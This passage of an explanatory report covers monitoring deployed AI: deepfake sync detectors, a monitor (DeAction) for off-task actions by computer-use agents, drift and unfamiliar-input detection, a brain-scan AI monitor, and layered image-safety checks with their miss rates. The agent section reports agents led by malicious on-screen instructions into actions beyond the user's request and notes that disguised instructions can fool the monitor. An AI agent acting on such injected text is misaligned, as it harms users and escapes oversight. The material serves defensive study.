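where aₜ is the embedding of the sound, vₜ is the embedding of the mouth, and the last two parts multiply and subtract them entry by entry. Suppose the sound of a wide-open vowel has the embedding (0.9, 0.2). If the mouth is open and has (0.8, 0.1), the differences are only 0.1 and 0.1. If it is closed and has (0.1, 0.9), they are 0.8 and 0.7. A small network summarises the lists for the whole clip and gives a verdict.

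Without pretraining, a version that summarised the sound and the mouth separately before comparing them recognised only about 6% of videos with a replaced soundtrack, while the version that compared them frame by frame recognised more than 90%. The final detector averaged 95.8% across real videos and four kinds of fake, and passed 99.1% of the real ones. SyncNet, an older timing check that the team reproduced for comparison, passed only 25.6% of real videos.

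Accuracy fell to 82.8% on fakes from a generator that the detector had not been trained on, so an operator should expect weaker results as new generators appear. Human reviewers would not compensate for this, since ten observers recognised only 35% to 37% of the fakes in which software had regenerated the mouth. A reviewer who relies on watching a flagged video may therefore clear it wrongly.

A larger test had less encouraging results. For *BabelFake* (2026), Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach recorded 496 consenting people in five languages and made about 380,000 fake clips with 11 video methods and four voice-cloning tools. The best detector they tested, SpeechForensics, looks for mismatches between speech and lips. Its overall AUROC was 0.80, but its score ranged from 0.97 to 0.44 depending on how the fake was made. The team tried five of the video methods with both cloned and authentic speech,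 and for each one the score was 0.09 to 0.33 lower with authentic speech. The detector also did worse on people who did not identify as white, at 0.75 compared with 0.81.

Another detector, trained only to recognise well-matched sound and lips, had an AUROC of 0.19. It usually rated fakes as better matched than real recordings, possibly because generators produce cleaner synchronisation than a home webcam. Reversing its verdicts would have given 0.81, slightly better than SpeechForensics, but an operator would need labelled examples to discover this.

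A face swap can leave speech and mouth movements in agreement, so checking whether they match is a poor way to detect one. *SAVe* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.89 for a synchronisation check on one kind of lip-sync fake, but only 0.68 to 0.71 on face swaps. Training on heavily compressed video lowered the score for the whole test collection from about 0.85 to 0.66. Services that compress uploads should run the check on the original file.

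Dubbing is an obvious source of false alarms because a dubbed film pairs the original picture with a different speaker's voice, as does one type of fake that Zong and colleagues trained their detector to flag. They name dubbing as a legitimate use of lip-sync tools, but their real test videos were unaltered, so the 99.1% pass rate does not measure how the detector handles dubbed films. For a video platform, adding a label such as "The sound may not be original" would be safer than removing the video.

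### Does an agent's action fit the request and the screen?

An agent that uses a computer reads the screen and responds with clicks and typing. A monitor can compare three things before each action: the user's request, the current screen and the action the agent proposes. Suppose a user asks an agent to reorder an ammonia cleaner, and the agent is about to open the user's email. The click is permitted and the email program is harmless, but the action has nothing to do with the order. Text on the shop's page may have diverted the agent, or the agent may have made a mistake.

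Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, set three conditions for an acceptable action. It must serve the user's request rather than another instruction, it must not have unauthorised or undesired consequences, and it must plausibly help to complete the task. An inefficient action can still be acceptable. Annotators applied these conditions to 2,264 actions and judged 1,000 unacceptable. Of those, 562 followed malicious instructions on the screen, 210 caused harm by mistake and 228 were merely irrelevant. The team had inserted many of the mistakes into normal recordings because natural examples are rare.

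The team's monitor, DeAction, first runs a quick check that approves clearly appropriate actions. If the check can't approve an action, a slower analysis looks for suspicious instructions on the screen, interprets the click, predicts its result and compares that with the request. The monitor receives short written summaries of earlier steps instead of screenshots. In a test on part of the data, the summaries gave better results than the screenshots and cut the time per step from 18 seconds to 11.

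The table compares DeAction with two earlier methods that the team adapted for computer use, all three running on GPT-5.1 Thinking. The false positive rates follow from the precision, the recall and the number of actions in each group.

| Method | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeAction | 89.9% | 76.8% | 7% |
| Task Shield | 61.3% | 73.6% | 37% |
| InferAct | 56.0% | 70.1% | 44% |

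All three methods catch a similar share of bad actions, but the earlier methods also stop far more good actions. Even a 7% false-alarm rate is high for an agent that takes many steps. If the errors were independent, a harmless task of 20 steps would have about a 75% chance of at least one false alarm. DeAction therefore explains the problem to the agent and lets it propose another action, up to three times, which makes a false alarm less disruptive than a block. In live tests, DeAction flagged 16% of steps, and 78% of those ended in an action that DeAction accepted.

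The live tests used a faster model, GPT-5.1 Instant, and three agents. On tasks with malicious instructions on the screen, the share of successful attacks fell from 60% to 6%, from 42% to 4% and from 32% to 2%. These percentages are all even, which suggests about 50 tasks per agent, so the 2% may represent a single attack. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 42.9% to 40.7% for one agent and rose slightly for the other two.

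On average, the check took 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds per step. That would be far too slow for conversation but is tolerable for an agent working in the background. Ning and colleagues also found that well-disguised instructions could deceive the monitor, and that it sometimes wrongly predicted what a click at a given point on the screen would do. The monitor examines the same screenshot as the agent, so some misleading content can mislead both.

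### When agreement is the wrong test

Content can be dangerous even when its channels agree. A photo of bleach and ammonia matches the question "Can I mix these?", and the wrong answer "Yes, you can mix the bleach and the ammonia" names both products correctly. In a genuine video of someone making a threat, the lips match the words. When an agent sends abusive messages because its user asked it to, its actions match the request. These cases need a monitor that checks the content itself, such as a guard model with access to all the channels.

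Channels can also disagree for good reasons. Many memes are funny because the words don't fit the picture, as when someone posts a photo of a collapsed cake with the caption "Nailed it". A documentary may play a historian's voice over footage of someone else talking. Disagreement is strong evidence of a problem only when the channels are supposed to match, as a product label and the assistant's description of it are. In a social media post, it is at most a reason to look further.

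Shared errors are harder to notice because they produce no alarm. If an encoder gives two differently labelled bottles nearly the same embedding, any check that relies on that encoder will treat them as the same product. Suppose the assistant misreads 200 of 10,000 labels, and a second label reader also misreads 2%, independently of the assistant. The second reader exposes about 196 of the 200 errors and raises about 196 false alarms on labels the assistant read correctly. If the second reader instead uses the same image encoder as the assistant and repeats 160 of its mistakes, it exposes only 40 errors and raises 40 false alarms. Half the alarms are correct in both cases, but the total falls from 392 to 80 when the encoder is shared, and an operator who looks only at the alarms could conclude that the assistant reads labels well.

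## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and gradual change

A second label reader helps least with a bottle unlike any that either reader has processed, because both may fail on it in the same way. An operator can try to detect such inputs directly, which involves two tasks. One is to decide whether a single input is out of distribution, meaning unlike those the developers used to train or test the system. The other is to decide whether the whole stream of inputs has drifted. A photo of a cat sent to software that reads brain scans is out of distribution, but one such photo a month is not drift. If the hospital replaces its scanner, every scan may change slightly, which is drift even if no single scan stands out.

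### Scoring a single input

The cheapest score uses probabilities that a classifier already computes. The network gives each category a raw score z, and the softmax formula turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The monitor treats an input as unfamiliar if the model's highest probability is low. Suppose a scan reader gives a brain scan a raw score of 4 for "bleed" and 1 for "no bleed", which makes the probability of a bleed 0.95. A photo of a cat might get −2 and −5. Both raw scores are much lower, but the gap between them is still 3, so the highest probability is again 0.95 and the monitor doesn't flag the photo.

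Ferreira and colleagues list an alternative, the energy score, which depends on the overall level of the raw scores. Its main term, ln(exp(z₁) + exp(z₂)), is 4.05 for the scan and −1.95 for the cat, so it would separate them.

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding lies from the familiar ones, relative to how widely those spread:

M(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new embedding, μ is the average of the familiar embeddings, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. If an embedding has only two numbers and they vary independently, the formula becomes

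M(x) = √(((x₁ − μ₁)/σ₁)² + ((x₂ − μ₂)/σ₂)²)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations, the typical spread of each number. Suppose familiar scans average (10, 4), with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5.

| New scan | Ordinary distance from (10, 4) | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| A, at (14, 4) | 4 | 4/2 = 2 |
| B, at (10, 6) | 2 | 2/0.5 = 4 |

B is closer to the average than A, but it differs from the average in a direction in which familiar scans hardly vary. If familiar scans follow a bell-shaped distribution, about one in seven lies at least as far out as A, but only one in 3,000 lies at least as far out as B. A threshold of 3 would flag B but not A.

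The assumption of a bell shape can fail badly. If half the familiar scans cluster around (0, 0) and half around (10, 0) because the hospital owns two scanners, the average is (5, 0), where there are no scans. A new scan at (5, 0) would still have a Mahalanobis distance of zero. If the operator knows the groups, one remedy is to fit a separate average to each.

The distance to the k-th nearest stored example needs no such assumption. The monitor keeps the embeddings of familiar inputs, sorts them by their distance from the new one and uses the k-th distance in the list as its score:

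d(x) = |x − x₍ₖ₎|

The scan at (5, 0) is about 5 away from its closest neighbours, so this method flags it. With k = 1, a single cat photo stored by mistake would make every similar cat look familiar, whereas with k = 10 it would take ten such photos. The drawbacks are search time and storage. A million embeddings of 1,000 numbers each take up about 4 gigabytes.

Both distances miss any detail that the embeddings lose. Estimating the probability of the raw picture avoids this problem, but models that do so can assign higher probabilities to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones.

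### Why a new scanner is harder to detect than a cat

The survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) distinguishes far cases, which clearly differ from the familiar data, from near cases, which resemble it. For a scan reader, the cat is a far case. A scan from a new machine is a near case because it still shows a head, and its slightly different noise and contrast may fall within the range of the old scans.

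Suppose familiar scans have scores with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is set at 1.64 so that 95% of them pass. The cat scores 8 and raises an alarm. If the new machine raises the average score by 1, only 26% of its scans exceed the threshold. To catch 90% of them, the operator would have to lower the threshold so far that it also flagged 61% of the familiar scans.

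Benchmarks show a similar gap, although their near cases are usually new categories that resemble the known ones, whereas a new scanner changes only how the picture looks. Many detectors for vision-language models use CLIP. They compare a picture with a caption for each known category and treat the picture as unfamiliar if no caption fits clearly better than the rest.

*COOkeD* (2025) reports that five CLIP-based detectors all did much worse on near cases than on far ones. When the familiar pictures came from a collection of textures, none reached an AUROC of 0.70 on near cases, where guessing gives 0.50. Detection also became harder as the list of known categories grew. With the same unfamiliar pictures, scores on near cases were more than 10 points lower with 1,000 categories than with 200. This is discouraging for a general assistant, whose users can photograph anything and which therefore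 has no fixed list.

Some detectors generate names for unfamiliar categories they might encounter. In the *COOkeD* tests, this brought no benefit on the textures or on a collection of aerial pictures, but COOkeD's own method, which adds a classifier trained on the familiar pictures, did help. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) describes a detector that uses a multi-round conversation with a multimodal language model, and reports consistent gains over an earlier method on both near and far cases. Both sets of results come from papers promoting their own methods.

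A different kind of benchmark measures how well the models themselves answer questions about unfamiliar pictures. In *OODBench* (2026), GPT-4o's accuracy was 93% on familiar pictures but 58% and 42% on two unfamiliar sets. Gemini's was 88%, 52% and 35%. The published precision and recall imply that the questions have two possible answers, each correct equally often, so guessing would give 50%. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 42% to 45% on one unfamiliar set but lowered it from 58% to 52% on the other.

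These models are older, and their scores below chance suggest that one set of pictures contains a disproportionate number that mislead them, so an assistant would probably do better on unfamiliar pictures in everyday use. Still, the results show that a model can do well on familiar pictures and no better than guessing on others. Its accuracy on the familiar ones doesn't reveal this, so an operator would want a warning when pictures are unfamiliar.

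### Testing the stream for drift

The new scanner is much easier to detect from many scans than from one. In the example above, it raises the score by one standard deviation, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in a single scan. But the average of 100 scans normally varies by a tenth of a standard deviation, so the same shift is ten times the usual variation.

A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. It can be applied to embeddings.

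1. Take the embeddings of 500 scans from a reference month and 500 from this week, and average each group.
2. Measure the distance between the two averages. Suppose it is 0.30.
3. Mix all 1,000 embeddings, split them at random into two groups of 500 and measure the distance again. Repeat this 1,000 times.
4. Count the random splits with a distance of at least 0.30. If there are 3, chance alone would produce such a difference about 0.3% of the time, and the monitor reports drift.

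This version compares only averages, so it would miss a change in which half the scans became brighter and half darker by the same amount. Other two-sample tests compare the whole spread of values.

The population stability index (PSI), which banks use to check whether their loan applicants have changed, measures the size of a shift. The operator sorts inputs into groups and compares each group's share then and now:

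PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose the photo-and-voice assistant sorts photos by brightness. Last month 20% were dark, 60% normal and 20% bright. This week 30% are dark, 50% normal and 20% bright.

| Photos | Old share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |
| Normal | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 × ln(0.833) = 0.018 |
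| Bright | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.059 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means little change and a PSI above 0.25 means a large change, so 0.059 would not raise an alarm. But the rule is only a convention, and a rise of ten percentage points could matter a great deal if the assistant handles dark photos badly.

PSI also ignores how many photos the shares come from. With 100 photos in each period, chance would produce a shift at least this large about 23% of the time, according to a standard two-sample test for shares (the chi-squared test). With 1,000 in each, it would do so less than one time in a million. An operator needs both PSI and a significance test, because a busy service collects so much data that even a trivial change is statistically significant. A daily test with a 5% risk of a false alarm would raise about 18 false alarms a year if nothing changed.

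Neither measure shows what caused the drift or whether it is harmful. Photos get darker every winter, for example, so a comparison with the same month last year may be more useful than one with last month.

### When only the pairing changes

An operator who tests each channel separately can miss a serious fault. Suppose half the photos users send to an assistant show cleaning products and half show food, while half their questions are about cleaning and half are about eating. A software fault starts attaching photos to the wrong users' questions.

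| Photo and question | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning product, question about cleaning | 45% | 25% |
| Cleaning product, question about eating | 5% | 25% |
| Food, question about cleaning | 5% | 25% |
| Food, question about eating | 45% | 25% |

Half the photos still show cleaning products, and half the questions are still about cleaning. The PSI for each channel is therefore zero, but for the four combinations of photo and question type it is 0.88, far above the usual limit for a large change. The operator could also track the average similarity between the embeddings of each photo and its question, which should fall when the two no longer match.

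Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Four channels with ten groups each produce 10,000 combinations, so 10,000 requests would average only one per combination. Testing the six pairs of channels instead reduces this to 600 combinations, which is manageable for a busy service but can miss a change that involves three channels at once.

Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, likewise warn that monitoring one of two inputs is not enough, and that combining them for analysis can introduce new errors. To limit overhead, they recommend monitoring only the data paths that face a realistic threat. Their example is a design for a heart-disease system that uses heart traces, ultrasound images and patient records. When combining these inputs, such a system could match a scan with the wrong patient's history.

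The paper presents the design without testing it, but it suggests a simple way to test a monitor, which is to alter familiar data and check whether the monitor raises an alarm. An operator of the assistant could, for example, shuffle the questions in a copy of last month's records and run the drift tests on the result.

### Stanford's monitor for brain-scan software

Radiology accounts for about 76% of the AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised, according to *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, a Stanford University policy brief (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026). Hospitals usually buy these products as closed systems and can't read their internal signals. The study behind the brief, *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), tested a monitor that needs only the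 scan and the product's output.

The product looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. The monitor consists of five other neural networks of different designs, which the team trained for the same task on 18,370 public scans. Each network gives a yes or no, and the monitor counts how many agree with the product. Disagreement is a sign that the scan is difficult, either because it is unusual or because the bleed is small, so the monitor doesn't measure unfamiliarity directly.

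The team ran the monitor on 2,919 scans from its own institution, 1,315 of which showed a bleed. The results below are for one of the two products it monitored, a commercial one with FDA clearance.

| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

If any disagreement counted as an alarm, the monitor would catch 454 of the product's 592 errors, a recall of 77%. It would also raise 848 false alarms, on 36% of the scans that the product had judged correctly. The other 138 errors, where all five networks agreed with the product, are worse than ordinary misses because the agreement is falsely reassuring. In 117 of them, the patient had a bleed that neither the product nor any of the networks found. These bleeds were mostly very faint, and the remaining 21 errors were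 largely on scans with features that closely resemble bleeding. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that such agreement could mislead doctors.

The team set different rules for the two verdicts to reduce false alarms. If the product reports a bleed and no more than two of the five networks agree with it, the monitor signals reduced confidence, and the radiologist should read the scan as usual, without relying on the product. If the product reports no bleed, the monitor gives this warning only if all five networks disagree with it. For either verdict, the monitor signals increased confidence if all five agree, and leaves confidence unchanged in the remaining cases.

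The value of these warnings depends on how common bleeds are. The team resampled its scans to imitate three groups of patients and compared the relative gain in accuracy with the rate of false alarms.

| Scans with a bleed | "Bleed" verdicts: gain | "Bleed" verdicts: false alarms | "No bleed" verdicts: gain | "No bleed" verdicts: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
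| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The 38% gain looks large because the product's reports of bleeding are unreliable when bleeds are rare. The study's counts imply that about 46% of these reports would be correct at that rate, and a relative gain of 38% would raise that to about 63%. For "no bleed" verdicts, the warnings clearly help only in the group with the most bleeds. Fang and colleagues conclude in the brief that false alarms often outweigh the benefit when bleeds are rare. But this comparison gives an unnecessary review the same weight as a corrected error. A missed bleed can kill, so a hospital could reasonably accept several unnecessary reviews to find one.

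An operator also needs to know which of its departments each row describes. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* links the favourable result for "no bleed" verdicts to emergency departments. Of the study's 8,935 scans, however, 6.5% of those from emergency units showed a bleed, compared with 34.8% of those from in-patients. On those figures, the warnings would be most useful for in-patients.

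All the gains assume that radiologists correct every error in the cases flagged for reduced confidence. No radiologists worked with the monitor in the study, so it doesn't show how often they would be persuaded, or how soon false alarms would lead them to ignore the monitor. The brief reports that performance differed by gender, age and race. A hospital would need labelled scans to build its own version. The study found that the benefit of more training data levelled off at about 10,000 scans, while the brief puts this point at a quarter of the full set, or about 4,600.

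The same monitor could detect drift. All five networks agreed with the product on 55% of the test scans. At a hospital with a similar mix of patients and 500 scans a week, chance should move that share by only about two percentage points, so a fall to 45% would be a reason to investigate. Fang and colleagues propose tracking agreement over time but have not tested it.

Other monitoring is retrospective. In *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues evaluated a commercial bleed detector on 332,809 head scans from 37 US radiology practices and assessed whether ChatGPT could automate such checks. A retrospective review this large can reveal patterns that no single hospital would notice.

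*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader framework that Stanford's hospitals already use. The framework covers a system's integrity, performance and impact, and requires specific actions when the system fails to behave as intended.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

The Stanford monitor belongs to one of several families of detector that Ferreira and colleagues compare in their survey. Each family misses different cases.

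| Method | Works best on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Image processing on the raw picture | Sensor defects, changes in light or weather | Misses new categories and familiar objects in unusual forms |
| A network that compresses and rebuilds the picture, with a poor copy as the warning | Subtler changes in what the picture shows | May learn different features from the model it monitors |
| The model's own confidence | New categories, degraded pictures, deliberate alterations | Does less well at finding the model's actual mistakes |
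| Agreement among several models | Errors that the models do not share | Needs several times the computation |
| A second sensor, such as a laser | Wrong positions and shapes | Can't check a purely visual category |

The survey's most important finding for operators is the weakness listed for confidence scores, which applies more widely. In an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, most detectors of unfamiliar inputs produced many false alarms and misses when judged against the model's actual errors. Ferreira and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between what the detectors are designed to detect and what the system needs.

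Better detectors would not remove the mismatch. Even the perfect detector that Guérin and colleagues simulated missed errors on familiar pictures, and such errors make up a larger share of the total when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose the assistant receives 10,000 photos, 200 of them unfamiliar, and misreads 30% of the unfamiliar photos and 2% of the rest. It would make 60 errors on unfamiliar photos and 196 on familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar photos would raise 200 alarms, 140 of them on photos that the assistant had read correctly, and would catch only 60 of the 256 errors, or 23%.

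Checking only low-confidence results can also miss most errors. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* describes a prototype bleed detector that attaches a confidence score to its results. Treating the 73 scans that scored below 60% (about 2.5% of the total) as suspicious reduced missed bleeds from 19 to 16. The remaining 16 scored at least 60%, so a radiologist who reviewed only the low-scoring scans would not have seen them.

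## Setting thresholds, combining checks and estimating what they miss

The right threshold for a monitor depends on how well the monitor separates unsafe requests from harmless ones, and at least as much on how rare unsafe requests are.

### When one request in 10,000 is unsafe

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and 1,000 of them are unsafe, a base rate of 0.01%. Its monitor has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate, far better than any guard model's results on UnsafeBench. It flags 950 of the unsafe requests and 99,990 of the 9,999,000 harmless ones. Precision is 950/100,940, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer would go through roughly 105 false alarms for every real case.

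The same calculation is quicker in odds:

odds that an alarm is real = (unsafe requests / harmless requests) × (recall / false positive rate)

The second fraction, the likelihood ratio, is 0.95/0.01 = 95 for this monitor. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds by 95, but they start at 1 to 9,999, so they rise only to about 1 to 105. For half the alarms to be real, the ratio would have to be about 10,000. With 95% recall, the monitor could then wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless requests.

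Users of OpenAI's image tools create 4 billion images a week, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026). A check that wrongly blocked 1% of them would stop 40 million images a week. Rates well below 1% are possible, at least for text. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's classifiers for its chatbot Claude cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4% and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. At that rate, 4 billion requests would still produce about 15 million extra refusals.

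### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. The table shows by how much, assuming the scores of harmless and unsafe requests follow bell curves of the same width. The first row describes the monitor above.

| False positive rate | Recall | Unsafe requests caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 81% | 811 | 9,999 | 7.5% |
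| 0.01% | 60% | 600 | 1,000 | 37% |

Which row is best depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If the monitor's score is a reliable probability p that the request is unsafe, an alarm is worth raising when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If the alarm only adds a safety warning to the reply, and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary warning, the alarm is worthwhile when the probability of a real problem exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. If the alarm closes someone's account, and a wrongful closure is as bad as a miss, the probability has to exceed 50%. One score can therefore have several thresholds, each triggering a different action.

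Scores are often not reliable probabilities, though. Developers usually train classifiers on collections with many unsafe examples, because a realistic mix would contain almost none. If half the training examples were unsafe, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an item from that mix is unsafe. At a base rate of one unsafe item in 10,000, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 9,999, a probability of about 0.09%. An operator who set the threshold at 0.9 expecting nine in ten alarms to be real would get far more false alarms than expected.

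Published accuracy figures may not help much either. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free moderation model that accepts text and, in six of its 13 categories, images. It returns a score for each category as well as a yes-or-no flag, so developers can choose their own thresholds. OpenAI gives accuracy figures only for text, ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, where 1 is perfect. These figures summarise precision across all thresholds, and precision depends on how many unsafe examples the test contained. A developer who wants to screen photos with this model has to measure its accuracy on them.

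### A second check on flagged cases

Adding a second check can remove false alarms and lose less recall than raising the threshold. Suppose the second check has 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate and examines only the 100,940 requests that the first check flagged. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, the second also flags about 903 of the 950 real cases and about 2,000 of the 99,990 false alarms. Precision rises to about 31% and overall recall falls to about 90%. Raising the first check's threshold enough to cut its false alarms to 2,000 would make it miss a third of the unsafe cases.

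The operator could instead run both checks on all traffic and block any request that either one flags. This catches almost everything, but it also produces the false alarms of both checks.

| Arrangement | Recall | False positive rate | Unsafe requests missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 95% | 1% | 50 | 99,990 | 0.9% |
| Both must fire | 90.25% | 0.02% | 97 | 2,000 | 31% |
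| Either may fire | 99.75% | 2.98% | 2 or 3 | 297,970 | 0.3% |

Blocking when either check fires makes sense if the operator can tolerate false alarms or if each check is very precise. If the action is hard to reverse, it makes sense to require both checks to fire.

The 31% precision depends heavily on the two checks being independent. *Agentic Security* (2026) points out that the likelihood ratios of independent checks multiply (here 95 × 47.5 = 4,512), but that two checks built on the same family of models tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose the second check repeats the first one's mistake on 10% of the false alarms and judges the rest independently. It then confirms about 11,800 false alarms instead of 2,000, and precision drops from 31% to 7%. *Agentic Security* recommends a second check that differs from the first in something important, such as the company that made the model or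 the kind of evidence it uses.

A weak second check can also dismiss attacks that the first one caught. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a monitor for agents in which a classifier screens every tool call (the agent's request to run a command) and a language model reviews the calls the classifier flags. With a 2-billion-parameter reviewer, the false positive rate fell from 16.35% to 4.45% and the monitor still caught every attack in the test. A smaller reviewer cleared two attacks that the classifier had correctly flagged. The average delay rose from 4 to 764 milliseconds, partly because 63% of calls went to the reviewer. Sending the reviewer only the classifier's most serious alarms cut that share to 43% and produced fewer false alarms.

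How much computing the arrangement saves depends on the share of traffic that reaches the second check. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) gives the formula:

share forwarded = base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

In the example, the first check forwards 1% of the 10 million daily requests. If the second check takes 1.5 seconds per request, it needs 42 hours of computing a day instead of the 4,167 it would need for all of them. In the fabric inspection system, the first check caught every defect but also flagged 49% of the flawless pictures. It therefore forwarded 53% of all pictures, 85% of them false alarms, and saved only 5.1% of the computing. The paper projects a saving of about 45% if the false positive rate were 1%.

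The second check examines only what the first one flags, so the first should have a lower threshold than it would need on its own. In the bell-curve example, a first check that flags 5% of harmless requests has 99% recall. This raises overall recall with the second check from 90% to 94%, but false alarms rise fivefold to about 10,000 and the second check has five times the work.

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes another arrangement, in which the first check immediately classifies clear cases as harmful or harmless and forwards only cases that score close to the threshold. The width of this band needs care when the threshold is low. With a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 forwards scores between 0.10 and 0.20, but one of 0.15 forwards everything from 0 to 0.30, which probably includes most harmless traffic.

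Large AI companies use such sequences in their products. According to *Exstill*, Anthropic now screens all of Claude's traffic with a simple check on the model's internal signals and sends flagged traffic to a stronger combination of checks. To guard against biological misuse of GPT-5's thinking models, OpenAI ran a fast classifier that recognised the topic, followed by a reasoning model that judged whether the user could see the answer.

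### ChatGPT Images 2.0: blocking when either layer fires

OpenAI's *System Card* (April 2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes an either-check arrangement with two layers, in which any one check can stop a request. At the prompt layer, classifiers examine the request and can block it before generation begins. At the image layer, a guard model that reasons about OpenAI's policies checks the text and pictures that go into the generator, then checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

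To test the layers, OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts meant to produce prohibited images and ran them. An automated grader decided which of the resulting images broke the rules, based on the consensus of ten judgements per image. For every violating image, OpenAI recorded whether each layer would have caught it. In thinking mode, where the model reasons and can use tools before drawing, the first run produced few violating images, so OpenAI repeated the prompts until it had 6,944 images.

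| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Judged to violate policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by either | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

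In standard mode, the prompt layer caught 60 of the 87 images that the image layer would have missed, leaving 27 undetected. This is a good result for the weaker of the two layers.

Independent layers would have done slightly better. The image layer missed 12.7% of the 685 violating images and the prompt layer missed 22.8%, so if their mistakes were unrelated, both would have missed about 20 (12.7% × 22.8% × 685). The actual number was 27. The prompt layer caught 78% of the images that the image layer also caught, but only 69% of those it missed. This suggests that some cases are hard for both, though chance alone would produce a gap of this size about one time in 20. In thinking mode, OpenAI found 58 misses, close to the 56 that would be expected if the layers were independent.

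In thinking mode, the checks caught a smaller share of violating images, but the violating images they missed still made up about the same share of all images. OpenAI explains that it trained the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe picture, so fewer violating images reached the checks. The remaining ones probably came from prompts with a less obvious purpose, which would explain why the prompt layer caught fewer than half of them. This fits the earlier finding that text guard models are best at catching requests the assistant would refuse anyway.

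OpenAI also reports that 99.1% of the prompts in standard mode led to a safe outcome. This figure is a poor measure of the checks, because it includes the 2,427 images that the grader found harmless and would be 100% if the checks blocked every image. Judging the checks also requires the false positive rate, which OpenAI did not publish for Images 2.0, although readers could work it out from its figures for Sora 2. For pictures that might help someone make a biological weapon, OpenAI tested the monitor on 772 images and reported that recall and precision were comparable to those of its text monitors, but gave neither figure.

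### Images 2.5: a lower rate that may be chance

In September 2026, OpenAI tested two versions of its next model, Sunburst and Flare, against Images 2.0 on a fixed set of adversarial prompts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) sorts the results into three outcomes.

| | Safe image generated | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
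| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |

Sunburst's rate of unsafe images is a third lower than that of Images 2.0, but the difference isn't statistically significant. OpenAI used McNemar's test, which ignores prompts on which both models had the same outcome and checks whether the rest favour one model more than chance would. OpenAI doesn't state how many prompts it used. The percentages would fit 2,200, with 24 unsafe images from Sunburst and 36 from Images 2.0. If no prompt produced unsafe images from both models, their outcomes would differ on 60 prompts, split 36 to 24, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

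Sunburst may still be safer, and a larger test could show it. The share of safe images did rise by a statistically significant amount for both new versions. However, OpenAI did not adjust for the number of comparisons. With ten rows of results, two new models and three outcomes, there were 60 comparisons, so about three would look significant by chance even if nothing had changed.

Some policy categories depend on the checks much more than others. For sexual content, Sunburst produced a safe image for 10.4% of the prompts, and the checks blocked 89.1%. For political content, 90.4% were safe and 9.2% were blocked. A fault in the checks would do much more damage for sexual content. The highest rates of unsafe images were for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, at 2.86% for Sunburst and 3.27% for Flare, compared with 2.45% for Images 2.0. OpenAI notes that this apparent increase is not significant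 either.

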